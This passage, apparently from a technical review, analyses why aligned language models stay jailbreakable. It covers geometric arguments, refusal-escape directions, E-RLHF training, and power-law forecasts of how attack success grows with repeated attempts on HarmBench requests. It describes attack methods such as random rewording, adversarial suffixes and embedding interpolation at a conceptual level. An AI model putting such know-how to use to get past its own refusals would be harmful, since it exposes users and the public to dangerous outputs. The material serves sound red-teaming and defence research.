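Su and colleagues' theorem is therefore best read as conditional: if alignment training leaves a model's outputs spread widely over the simplex, attackers with a modest reach will usually find a jailbreak. Their experiments measured attack success rates rather than γ_s, so they don't show how widely real models' outputs are spread.

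### The same argument about images

Theorem 2 closely follows *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which Su and colleagues name as their inspiration. Shafahi and colleagues asked whether any image classifier could resist small changes to its inputs. In their simplest case, the images are points on a sphere in n dimensions, and the classifier divides the sphere's surface into regions, one for each label.

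Their argument rests on a surprising fact about high dimensions. If a region covers half of a sphere, almost all of the other half lies very close to it. An attacker who can move any point a short distance can therefore carry nearly every point across the boundary, whatever shape the boundary has. For a label that covers no more than half of the sphere, a random image from that class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within distance ε, with probability at least

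1 − V × √(π/8) × exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Here V is the class's highest density divided by the uniform density, and it plays the same role as γ_s. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, the guarantee is 99.6%, but it disappears once V exceeds about 236.

The proof applies to every classifier, so it looked like very bad news in 2018. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises several related results, in which any division of a sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable regions leaves most points close to a different region. But Shafahi and colleagues list extremely concentrated classes as a way to avoid their theorems' conclusion. They call the question of inevitability "ill-posed", because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and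 Targeted Control* (2026) restates their condition on density: the probability approaches 1 as the dimension grows if the highest density stays bounded.

A thought experiment in the 2018 paper shows why this condition matters. It replaces every pixel in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, with a square block of identical pixels. Larger blocks add more dimensions, but the paper proves that they don't make the classification problem fundamentally harder to defend. The permitted change has to grow with the size of the image, and the density grows exactly as fast as the exponential term shrinks. Splitting one refusal into many wordings is similar, since it adds dimensions without adding anything for the attacker to exploit.

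Shafahi and colleagues also compared digit images enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. Classifiers for the photographs were far easier to fool, with or without special training. The researchers say this is at least partly because the photographs are more varied and so less concentrated.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts most of its probability into an exponentially small volume. This concentration isn't sufficient, because two classes might be concentrated in the same place. But a robust classifier does exist if the classes are concentrated in regions that are far enough apart. The paper gives an example on the sphere where the density of one class has no upper limit. Shafahi and colleagues' bound therefore doesn't rule out a robust classifier,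 and a flat boundary between the classes is robust.

The two proofs are compatible because each covers data that the other excludes. For language models, the counterpart of well-separated classes is a model whose outputs all keep the harmful probability below t − ε/2. Such a model resists every attacker with reach ε by definition, but this doesn't establish whether training will produce one. Similarly, Pal and colleagues' result shows that a robust classifier exists but doesn't, in general, show how to find it.

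The theory can at least be tested on real image data. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a method to estimate from samples how concentrated a data set is, meaning how close every sizeable region must come to most of the data. On standard image sets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best robust classifiers of the time usually made far more errors under attack than the estimated limit required. Geometry was therefore not the only reason for their weakness, and better training might still have helped. A similar measurement for language models would have to estimate how outputs are distributed over the simplex for many wordings of one request.

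Shafahi and colleagues point out that an image classifier might avoid adversarial examples by answering "I don't know" for almost all possible images, but an attacker could then make it useless by pushing images into that category. This defense is much more useful for language models, because a refusal is the desired answer when a user asks for help with a crime. A developer can make the model refuse nearly all inputs similar to such a request, and an attacker who causes even more refusals there has not jailbroken anything. The drawback arises only if the model also refuses harmless requests.

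### A training method based on the theory

Su and colleagues also proposed E-RLHF, a change to alignment training. The usual KL penalty keeps the model close to the reference model's answers even when the prompt is harmful, so it partly preserves the behaviour that the reward is supposed to remove.

In E-RLHF, the developer identifies the harmful prompts in the training data. For these, the penalty compares the model's answers to the original prompt with the reference model's answers to a safer version, made by adding a short prefix that asks for a safe reply. Everything else stays the same, and the researchers report that the change does not increase the computation needed for training. E-DPO makes the same substitution in direct preference optimisation.

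At the optimum, this works much like pruning the reference model before alignment training. In the earlier worked example, if the prefix lowered the reference model's probability of a harmful answer from 50% to 5%, the aligned model's chance of giving at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples would fall from 36% to about 2.4%.

Su and colleagues compared the two methods on a range of attacks and averaged the results:

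| Training | Average ASR, HarmBench | Average ASR, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.00% | 28.40% |
| E-DPO, best of four prefixes | 36.95% | 20.89% |
| E-DPO, weakest prefix | 41.90% | 28.98% |

According to the abstract, the method improved safety without reducing scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. The best of the four prefixes tested removed about an eighth of the successful jailbreaks on HarmBench and a quarter of those on AdvBench. The weakest made no improvement on HarmBench and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO on AdvBench, so an untested prefix is likely to bring a smaller gain than the best one did.

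In another variant, the researchers added the prefix to all prompts in the penalty term, including harmless ones. This mostly made the models less safe. The improvement therefore seems to depend on treating harmful prompts differently from the rest, which requires identifying them correctly.

These results support the training change more than the theory. Su and colleagues describe E-RLHF as a way to expand the set of safe responses, which fits the picture of zones in a simplex. But the benefit also follows from the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, which does not involve zones, the number of answers or an attacker with a fixed reach. A researcher could therefore have proposed the same change and predicted the same improvement without Theorem 2.

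The measurements were also unsuited to testing the theorem. The researchers used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per prompt, so the results don't show whether a refusal had a probability of 99% or 51%. A direct test would sample many answers to many wordings of each request, before and after E-DPO, and check whether the outputs had moved away from the harmful zone.

### Refusal-escape directions

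Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue for a similar conclusion in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, but they start from the prompt instead of the answers. They ask whether a slight change to a harmful prompt can make the model more likely to answer without changing how it interprets the request.

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Chen and colleagues treat embeddings as if they could vary continuously, although real tokens can't. They assume that, around a harmful prompt, only certain directions of change affect how the model interprets the prompt's harmful meaning. To find a refusal-escape direction, they take the direction that raises the model's tendency to answer fastest and remove the part that affects this meaning.

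As a toy example, suppose an input has two coordinates and only the first affects its meaning. The model's tendency to answer rises by 3 per unit of the first coordinate and 4 per unit of the second. The refusal-escape direction is then (0, 4), and a step of 0.1 along the second coordinate raises the tendency to answer by 0.4 without changing the meaning. In a perfectly aligned model, the second rate would be zero, so refusal would depend only on meaning.

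Chen and colleagues prove that the refusal-escape direction is an exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some come from the attention and MLP layers, which do most of the model's flexible computation. Others come from more rigid parts, such as the steps that rescale the model's internal numbers, and vanish only under special conditions. The attention and MLP layers must therefore cancel the contributions from the rigid parts near harmful prompts, while keeping the model useful on harmless ones.

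The proof that these demands conflict uses a property of analytic functions, which are functions that can be written as a power series near every point. If two analytic functions agree throughout a small region, they must agree throughout any connected region that contains it and on which both are analytic. So if the flexible layers cancel the unwanted contributions exactly near harmful prompts, their behaviour near harmless prompts is fixed as well. No setting of the parameters can then meet both demands unless this happens to be the behaviour that users need near harmless prompts. Chen and colleagues call this a conditional trade-off between safety and utility, and acknowledge that they haven't proved the condition holds for every model.

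The theorem rules out only exact cancellation of refusal-escape directions and sets no lower limit on what remains. For example, the function exp(10(x − 1)) is analytic and never zero, but it is below 0.00005 for all x ≤ 0 and reaches 1 at x = 1. A model could likewise make its refusal-escape directions very small near harmful prompts and still behave quite differently near harmless ones. The size of the remainder is what matters, as with the harmful probability that alignment training leaves behind.

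Chen and colleagues tested the idea on five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. For each combination of model and attack, across five attacks, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful prompt that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. They moved the embeddings in a straight line from the refused prompt to the jailbreak version and had a judge model check the answers along the way. Many answers became harmful in the first half of the path, and a good number within the first 5%.

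They also report that refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the change in the tendency to answer along these paths. Part of this result follows from how they set up the measurement. They used only the original prompt to estimate the directions that affect meaning, and filled in zeros where the jailbreak has extra tokens. If an attack only adds tokens, every change along the path occurs in those places, so the refusal-escape direction accounts for 100% of it by construction. They say future work should use independent estimates of meaning and compare successful jailbreaks with failed attempts and harmless rewordings.

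Because the geometry is local, the argument avoids several of the problems with Theorem 2. Chen and colleagues don't have to count answers or compare a model with a uniform distribution, and they study the attacker's reach, which Su and colleagues assume. But their attacker can move freely between embeddings, while a real one has to send text, and most points on a straight line between two prompts' embeddings don't correspond to any text. They also note that a developer may only need to reduce refusal-escape directions below some useful threshold, and they leave the trade-offs of doing so to future work.

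## Why does the success rate rise slowly as attempts are repeated?

The success rate rises slowly because some requests are far more resistant than others. A repeated sampling attack succeeds on the easy requests early, leaving those where each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. The average over a test set therefore climbs much more gradually than the curve for any single request.

### The 2024 experiments

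Hughes and colleagues ran the first large study of repeated sampling attacks. They put 159 HarmBench requests to eight language models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B, and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request. They changed the wording at random, without using the model's earlier replies, and stopped attacking a request once a judge model marked an answer as harmful. They then read all the marked answers and rejected those that were not harmful.

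When each request was sent once in its original wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. After 10,000 varied attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) was 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (as mentioned earlier), 89% for GPT-4o and 94% for Llama 3 8B. These models are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

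The way the rates rose is more useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already reached 41% after 100 attempts, so a hundred times as many attempts did not quite double its rate. Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted most of the curves well:

−ln(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b)

The constant a sets the starting level, and the exponent b sets how quickly the left side falls. When the ASR is close to 100%, the left side is almost the same as the failure rate. For example, at an ASR of 95%, the left side is 0.051 and the failure rate is 0.05.

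In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) fitted the same formula to the 2024 data and obtained the exponents below. The last column is calculated from b, since halving −ln(ASR) takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts.

| Model | ASR after 10,000 attempts | Exponent b | Attempts needed to halve −ln(ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 0.395 | 5.8 times as many |
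| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 0.312 | 9.2 times as many |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 0.256 | 15 times as many |

The same pattern also occurs outside jailbreaks. Earlier in 2024, Brown and colleagues reported this kind of curve for models that attempted each problem in a set of math problems 10,000 times. The power-law exponents for one family of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.37. A power law in the number of attempts is therefore not, by itself, evidence about safety training.

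### Forecasts from 1,000 attempts

If the power law holds, a short test can be used to predict the result of a longer one. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the attack success rate after many more. For text attacks, the forecasts for 10,000 attempts differed from the measured rate by an average of 4.4 percentage points. For image and speech attacks, which stopped at 7,200 attempts, the average errors were 6.3 and 2.5 points respectively. The average error over all models and types of attack was 4.6 points.

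These errors are small on a scale of 0 to 100%, but they are a larger fraction of the change being forecast. On the fitted curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ASR rises by only about 15 percentage points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

The forecasts were also consistently too low for models with high final success rates. Hughes and colleagues attributed part of the error to how they had smoothed the data. They simulated many runs of the attack by resampling the recorded outcomes. In these simulations, a request that had failed in all of the first 1,000 attempts had zero probability of succeeding, so the simulated curves flattened too early.

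To correct this, they gave each surviving request a small random probability between the lowest value they had seen for any other request and about one-thirtieth of that value. The error fell from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the text forecasts for the two Gemini models became too high. With image attacks, the forecasts were too high by 32 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

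Both versions used the same 1,000 attempts, so the difference between them came entirely from an assumption about requests for which no attempt had yet succeeded.

### One request and the average of many

Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that the power law is puzzling, because the failure rate on a single request should fall exponentially. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the failure rate after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. With p = 1%, it drops from 37% after 100 attempts to 0.004% after 1,000. Over the same range, a power law with an exponent of 0.3 would only halve −ln(ASR), where ASR is the attack success rate.

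Schaeffer and colleagues plotted a curve for each request and reported that every curve fell exponentially, as expected. This check provides limited evidence for jailbreaks. They calculated each curve from the number of attempts and successes, ignoring their order, so they could not have detected whether attempts influenced one another. The attack also stopped at its first success, which left little data on each request. The better reason to expect an exponential fall is that the attack generates each attempt independently.

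Differences in p between requests explain the slow rise. Suppose a test set has 160 requests in five groups, each ten times as resistant as the one before. The table gives the average number of requests that have not yet succeeded.

| p | Requests | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 27.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1% | 40 | 36.2 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
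| 0.1% | 20 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| All | 160 | 103.9 | 52.6 | 26.3 | 12.7 |
| Failure rate | | 65% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

Within each group, the number of surviving requests falls exponentially, and most groups go from nearly intact to nearly empty within two columns. The total only halves from one column to the next, as it would under a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. It falls slowly because when one group is nearly empty, the group two steps harder is still nearly intact. After 10,000 attempts, nearly all the surviving requests are among the 20 hardest, which make up an eighth of the list.

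The halving stops when there are no harder groups left. After 100,000 attempts, 3.7 requests would remain, not the 6.4 that another halving would give. Any finite test set has a hardest request, so the set's failure rate must eventually fall exponentially. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) suggests that this explains a late speed-up other researchers had reported. He also disputes that the exponent is constant before the speed-up.

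### The density of very resistant requests

Schaeffer and colleagues replaced the groups with a continuous distribution. Let f(p) be the density of per-attempt success probabilities over the requests, so that the area under f between two values is the share of requests in that range. The failure rate after N attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^N:

failure rate = ∫ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1

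They proved that the density near zero determines the shape of the curve. If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) for small p, where C and b are positive constants, then for large N

−ln(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole.

As the table shows, after N attempts almost all requests with p well above 1/N have succeeded, and almost none with p well below 1/N have. The failure rate is therefore roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If the density of p near zero is C × p^(b−1), integrating it from 0 to 1/N gives a share of (C/b) × N^(−b). A more precise calculation, which replaces (1 − p)^N with the nearly equal e^(−pN) for small p, changes only the constant C/b.

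The exponent b therefore measures how quickly requests become rarer as they get harder. With b = 1, dividing the threshold for p by 10 also divides the share of requests below it by 10. With b = 0.3, the same change only halves the share, so many requests remain at every level of difficulty.

Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. If −ln(ASR@N) approaches A × N^(−b) for large N, the density near zero must be close to (A/Γ(b)) × p^(b−1). This holds only under mild conditions: the density must be continuous near zero and not oscillate wildly there, and no group of requests may have p exactly equal to zero. The proof must exclude oscillation because the curve determines the share of requests below each small p, and a jagged density could give the same shares as a smooth one.

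The condition about zero matters more in practice. If 5% of requests could never succeed, the ASR would level off at 95% and the power law would end. Hughes and colleagues say their trends suggest the attack may eventually succeed on any request, but this requires that no such group exists, and ten thousand failed attempts can't establish that.

A wide spread of difficulty does not always give a power law. Hughes and colleagues noticed that the number of attempts needed for a jailbreak was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that if the per-attempt success probability p is itself spread evenly on that scale above some positive minimum, the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. Before then, it drops by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in attempts. This curve bends gently downward on log-log axes, as Hughes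 and colleagues' data did slightly for GPT-4o. A few orders of magnitude of data may not be enough to distinguish it from a true power law.

### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a convenient choice for probabilities because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and takes many shapes. With parameters α and β, its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1)

Near zero the second factor is almost 1, so the density behaves as p^(α−1) and the exponent b of the power law equals α.

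When α = 0.4 and β = 4, the mean of p is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, but about 30% of requests have p below 1% and about 12% have p below 0.1%. The table compares the failure rate under this distribution with that of a test set in which every request has p = 9.1%. For Beta(0.4, 4), C is about 0.76 and Γ(0.4) is about 2.22, so the power law is 1.69 × N^(−0.4).

| Attempts | All requests at 9.1% | Beta(0.4, 4), exact | Power law |
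|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.593 | 0.673 |
| 100 | 0.00007 | 0.264 | 0.268 |
| 1,000 | about 10^(−41) | 0.106 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.042 | 0.042 |

Both test sets have an ASR of 9.1% on the first attempt. After 100 attempts, the attack has succeeded on practically every request in the uniform set but on only 74% of those in the Beta set. Even an exact measurement of the success rate with one attempt per request is therefore a poor predictor of the rate after many attempts.

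By Bayes' rule, among requests on which N attempts have all failed, p follows a Beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 4 + N, so its mean is 0.4/(4.4 + N). The average chance that the next attempt succeeds falls from 9.1% at the start to 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. It falls because the easier requests tend to succeed early and leave this group, not because the model has become safer.

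### Why Llama 3 8B was different

For Llama 3 8B, the measured failure rate fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the absence of very resistant requests. The attack succeeded on every request within the 10,000 attempts, so requests did not cluster near p = 0, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

In the 160-request example, removing the 40 hardest requests would bring the failure rate to about 12% after 100 attempts and 0.0014% after 1,000. That is a roughly 9,000-fold drop, compared with a twofold drop for the full list.

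The statement that every request succeeded conflicts with the 94% success rate that Hughes and colleagues report. The 94% is probably the rate after people reviewed the answers and reclassified some apparent successes as failures. Because the attack stopped at the first apparent success, nobody knows how many more attempts those requests would have needed. Hughes and colleagues say that this regrading made the curve for Llama level off misleadingly at large N. Some of these requests may be very resistant, so the evidence that Llama had no tail of resistant requests depends partly on the judge model's mistakes.

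Even if the explanation is right, it applies only to a particular combination of model, attack and list of requests. With a harder list, the same model could have a tail of requests that very rarely succeed, which would produce a power law. The exponent b therefore depends on the attack and the requests as well as the model.

### Estimating the exponent from fewer attempts

The usual way to estimate b is to calculate the ASR for many values of N and fit a straight line to −ln(ASR) against N on log-log axes. The estimate can be wrong when N is small, because the power law holds only for large N. In the Beta(0.4, 4) example, a line through the exact values of −ln(ASR) at 10 and 100 attempts gives an exponent of 0.47 instead of 0.4.

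Schaeffer and colleagues instead estimated the distribution of p and worked out the curve from that. Their method has three steps:

1. Make the same number of attempts at every request and count the successes.
2. Choose a family of distributions and find the member that best matches the counts.
3. Calculate ASR@N from this distribution for any N, and take the exponent from the result.

It is hard to estimate p for requests with no successes, because after 100 attempts both a request with p = 0.1% and one with p = 0.001% will usually have none. But the researchers know how many requests had no successes, and they fit the distribution of p so that its share below 1/100 matches the fraction of requests with no successes. The shape of the fitted distribution then determines how that share is split between hard and extremely hard requests.

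On simulated data with a known exponent, the method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line, which means it needed between 100 and 10,000 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. On the real data, the two methods agreed closely for mathematical problems but less well for jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this is because the 2024 attack stopped at the first success.

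The saving comes from assuming that the pattern among the easier requests continues among those too hard to measure. In the 160-request example, 100 attempts at each of the 20 hardest requests would produce, on average, only 0.11 successes in total. The data would almost always look the same as if those 20 requests were impossible, in which case the ASR could never exceed 87.5%. Fitting a curve that rises towards 100% assumes that none of them are impossible.

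The choice of fitting method also matters. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, which shares several authors with the earlier paper, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found that the method put too much weight on the hardest requests. They proposed a replacement based on the Beta distribution, as Feng and colleagues later did.

### Why are some requests so resistant?

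The theorems explain the shape of the curve once the distribution of p is known, but not why p is one in ten for one request and one in a hundred thousand for another. Schaeffer and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the distribution has the form it does, though neither identifies what makes a particular request hard. The first is that people who build test sets aim for a range of difficulty, and the second is that researchers pay more attention to striking patterns such as power laws.

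Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each had needed and compared the rankings between models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Separate runs on a single model, GPT-4o mini, had correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so rankings from different models were almost as similar as rankings from repeated runs on one model.

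Much of a request's resistance therefore seems to be shared across different companies' models. This might be because all developers concentrate their training on the same dangerous subjects. It might also come from the judge, if some requests call for an answer so specific that models rarely produce one that counts as harmful. The agreement was weaker, between 0.3 and 0.5, for a version of Llama with circuit breakers, a defence that interrupts harmful processing inside the model, so resistance depends on the defence as well as the request.

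Under the mixture account, a low p may mean that the ill-behaved component rarely controls the output or that it is not very capable. Only the first is a success of alignment training, and an ASR curve looks the same in both cases.

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum suggests how modest differences in training could produce such a wide range. In the earlier example, with a penalty strength of 0.1, a reward gap of 1 between safe and harmful answers gave a 0.0045% probability of a harmful answer. A gap of 0.5 would raise that to about 0.67%, roughly 150 times higher. Suppose the gaps varied between requests according to an exponential distribution with a mean of one third. The density of p near zero would then scale as p^(−0.7), which gives a power law with an exponent of 0.3, close to the value for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

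This calculation shows only that the formula could produce such a curve. It assumes that training reaches the optimum, and it treats each request as a single fixed prompt, whereas p in a repeated sampling attack averages over many wordings. A developer with access to the reward model could test the idea by checking whether the requests with the largest reward gaps take the most attempts to jailbreak.

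## Which formula best predicts success after thousands of attempts?

Three papers from 2026 propose rival formulas for the attack success rate (ASR) after many attempts, and none has performed best on every kind of test. Biroli reports the most accurate long-range forecasts, up to 10,000 attempts per request, but only for small open models. Feng and colleagues' method needs far less data, and its forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points in tests that included a commercial model. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, explain why success sometimes comes much faster than a power law allows, but they report no forecast errors in their summary.

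All three formulas average over requests with different per-attempt success probabilities, p, but they differ in how many requests have a very small p. Feng and colleagues assume that the number of requests with p below a threshold falls by a constant factor each time the threshold is cut tenfold. In Biroli's model, that factor grows as the threshold falls. According to Halder and colleagues, if an attack is strong enough, no requests have a p below some minimum.

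### The Beta forecast

Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across requests, as in the previous section's worked example, and that attempts at the same request are independent. A tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. This avoids treating each request's observed share of successes as its true p, which matters most for requests with no successes.

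For large N the failure rate is close to C × N^(−α), where C depends on α and β. The tester could calculate C from the fitted values. But the same law holds roughly at n attempts, where the tester has already measured the failure rate, and dividing one by the other cancels C. This gives the anchored rule:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.4. The failure rate after 100 attempts is 40%, and making ten times as many attempts multiplies it by (1/10)^0.4, or about 0.40. The failure rate is then about 16%, so ASR@1,000 is about 84%. A larger α makes the failure rate fall faster, although the reverse appears in one passage of the paper.

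The forecast is fairly insensitive to errors in α. With any value from 0.35 to 0.45, the example gives an ASR@1,000 between 82% and 86%. The number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR is much less certain. For an ASR of 95%, the rule gives about 18,000 attempts if α is 0.4, 38,000 if it is 0.35, and 10,000 if it is 0.45.

### How accurate was it?

Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, using three kinds of attack, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts at each of the same 159 HarmBench requests that Hughes and colleagues used, so they could measure ASR@1,000 precisely. They then drew 100 of the recorded attempts per request at random, made a forecast from those alone, and repeated this five times.

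Their baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true p and puts it into 1 − (1 − p)^N. It therefore gives a request that failed all 100 attempts no chance of success, and treats one that succeeded even once as almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts. In the worked example, the baseline would forecast an ASR@1,000 of about 60%, no higher than the rate after 100 attempts.

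The baseline missed the measured ASR@1,000 by an average of 12.04 percentage points and the anchored rule by 1.66. The introduction of the paper gives 1.25 for the anchored rule, but the 12 individual results average to 1.66, as the abstract says. Four of them show the range:

| Attack, model and judge | Measured ASR@1,000 | Anchored rule | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained text generator, GPT-4.1 mini, HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
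| Random variation, GPT-4.1 mini, language-model judge | 88.6% | 82.5% | 67.0% |
| Random variation, Llama 3.1 8B, language-model judge | 88.0% | 88.9% | 65.4% |
| Trained rewriter, GPT-4.1 mini, HarmBench classifier | 99.97% | 99.71% | 97.5% |

An error that is small in percentage points can be large in relative terms. In the last row, the forecast is off by only 0.26 points, but the predicted failure rate of 0.29% is about ten times the measured 0.03%. Several of the 12 combinations had an ASR above 98%, where any sensible method would have a small error in points.

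More data reduced the average error modestly, from 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request to 1.3 with 200. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.9 points.

Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues note this tendency to underestimate and leave its cause to future work. One possible cause is that the failure rate falls faster than any fixed power law, as Biroli claims.

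### When two attacks change places

Against GPT-4.1 mini, the random-variation attack of Hughes and colleagues was weaker than the trained text generator at one attempt but stronger at 15. The Beta distributions that Feng and colleagues fitted to the two attacks reproduce the reversal:

| Attempts per request | Trained generator (α = 0.16, β = 0.44) | Random variation (α = 0.37, β = 2.14) |
|---|---|---|
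| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

These percentages follow from the fitted values. The measured rates at 1,000 attempts were 75.2% and 92.6%.

The attack success rate (ASR) at one attempt is the average of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a given request. This average is α/(α + β), while the speed at which the ASR approaches 100% over many attempts depends only on α. The trained generator has a high average because it succeeds almost every time on some requests, but p is tiny for many others, and further attempts rarely succeed on those. A single-attempt test would therefore rank the two attacks wrongly for anyone worried about a persistent attacker.

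The exponent α also depends on the judge. For random variation against Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.81 with the HarmBench classifier and 0.54 with the language-model judge.

### Where a single Beta distribution fits badly

Feng and colleagues also checked whether the counts of successes fit a Beta distribution. Nine of the 12 combinations passed at the usual 5% level, one was marginal and two failed. The researchers partly attributed the poor fits to an excess of requests on which the attack succeeded almost always or almost never.

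Such a split can be consistent with a Beta distribution, which has a peak at each end when α and β are both below 1. Both fits for the trained generator against GPT-4.1 mini had this shape and passed. But no Beta distribution can combine a peak at zero with a separate cluster of moderately difficult requests, or include a group of requests with p exactly zero.

Fixed filters can produce a sharper split between requests. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 100 requests on Gemma 2 9B behind a separate filter, sending one fixed prompt per request 100 times. About 4.4% of attempts succeeded, all on the same 10 requests, which averaged 44 successes each. A filter that always gives the same verdict on the same prompt would have this effect. If it blocked every attempt at the other 90 requests, the ASR (here, the share of requests with at least one success) would stay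 at 10% however many attempts the attacker made, while a rising power law would predict steady gains.

Feng and colleagues offer an extension for this case. If a share π of the requests can never succeed, the formula becomes

ASR@N = (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

and the ASR levels off at 1 − π. As before, a short test can't tell impossible requests from extremely resistant ones, so π is hard to estimate.

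### A power law that turns into an exponential

In the experiments of Halder and colleagues, a power law described repeated sampling well until they added adversarial text to the prompt. They tested instruction-tuned Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench and other test sets, with Mistral 7B as the judge, and used two automated methods to produce the added text. Without it, the failure rate fell slowly with the number of sampled answers, k. With it, the failure rate could fall exponentially. Their formula covers both cases:

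failure rate ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

In a minimal model, let P be the probability that the language model answers safely in a given context, meaning the request and anything else that varies between cases. The attack's failure rate after k attempts is the average of P^k over contexts, so for large k only the safest contexts matter.

Now let e^(−μ) be the highest value that P approaches in any context, and write P = e^(−μ) × (1 − ε), where ε measures how far a context falls short of the safest. Then

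P^k = e^(−μk) × (1 − ε)^k

The first factor is the same for every context. The second has the same form as the expression in the previous section, with ε in place of p. If the share of contexts with ε below a small threshold is proportional to that threshold raised to the power ν, the average of the second factor falls as k^(−ν).

If some contexts come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the formula reduces to a power law. If even the safest context produces an unsafe answer 1% of the time, μ is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. With ν = 0.4 and C = 1, the difference looks like this:

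| Answers sampled | Failure rate, μ = 0 | Failure rate, μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.8% | 36.0% |
| 100 | 15.8% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 0.0003% |

The exponential factor takes over at around 1/μ answers, here 100. A test that stopped at 10 would give almost no warning of it.

Under the mixture account from earlier sections, added text could create such a minimum. Suppose the text gives the ill-behaved component a weight of at least 10% for every request, and this component produces a harmful answer half the time. Then p is at least 0.05 for every request, and μ is at least 0.05.

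### The spin-glass picture

Halder and colleagues also built a simplified model of text generation to show why adversarial text might have this effect. They based it on the physics of spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose atoms pull on one another in conflicting directions. No arrangement of the atoms can satisfy every pull at once, so the material has many low-energy states.

In the model, an answer is a string of symbols, each with one of two values. The prompt sets random weights that favour some combinations of symbols and penalise others. Each string's energy depends on these weights, and strings with lower energy are more probable. The low-energy strings form clusters, like valleys in a landscape. Halder and colleagues rank the valleys by a measure of their probability and label a fixed number of them unsafe.

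Adversarial text acts as an extra force towards the unsafe valleys. A weak force makes these valleys somewhat more probable, but some prompts remain almost perfectly safe, so the failure rate still follows a power law. A strong force gives the unsafe valleys a noticeable probability for every prompt, which raises μ above zero.

The model has only two possible tokens and no training process, so it can't predict μ for any real system. But it shows that one mechanism can produce both kinds of curve, depending on the strength of the attack.

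Halder and colleagues illustrate this with two real models under attack. On log-log axes, the curve for GPT-4.5, which they label "GPT-Turbo-4.5", stayed roughly straight, while the curve for Llama 3.2 3B bent sharply downwards. They conclude that stronger models keep power-law behaviour under adversarial text and weaker ones may not. Two models are weak evidence for a general rule about model strength. A straight line over a limited range also doesn't prove that μ is zero. If the curve stays straight up to 1,000 answers, for example, μ is probably well below 0.001, but the curve might still bend later.

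### Biroli's barrier model

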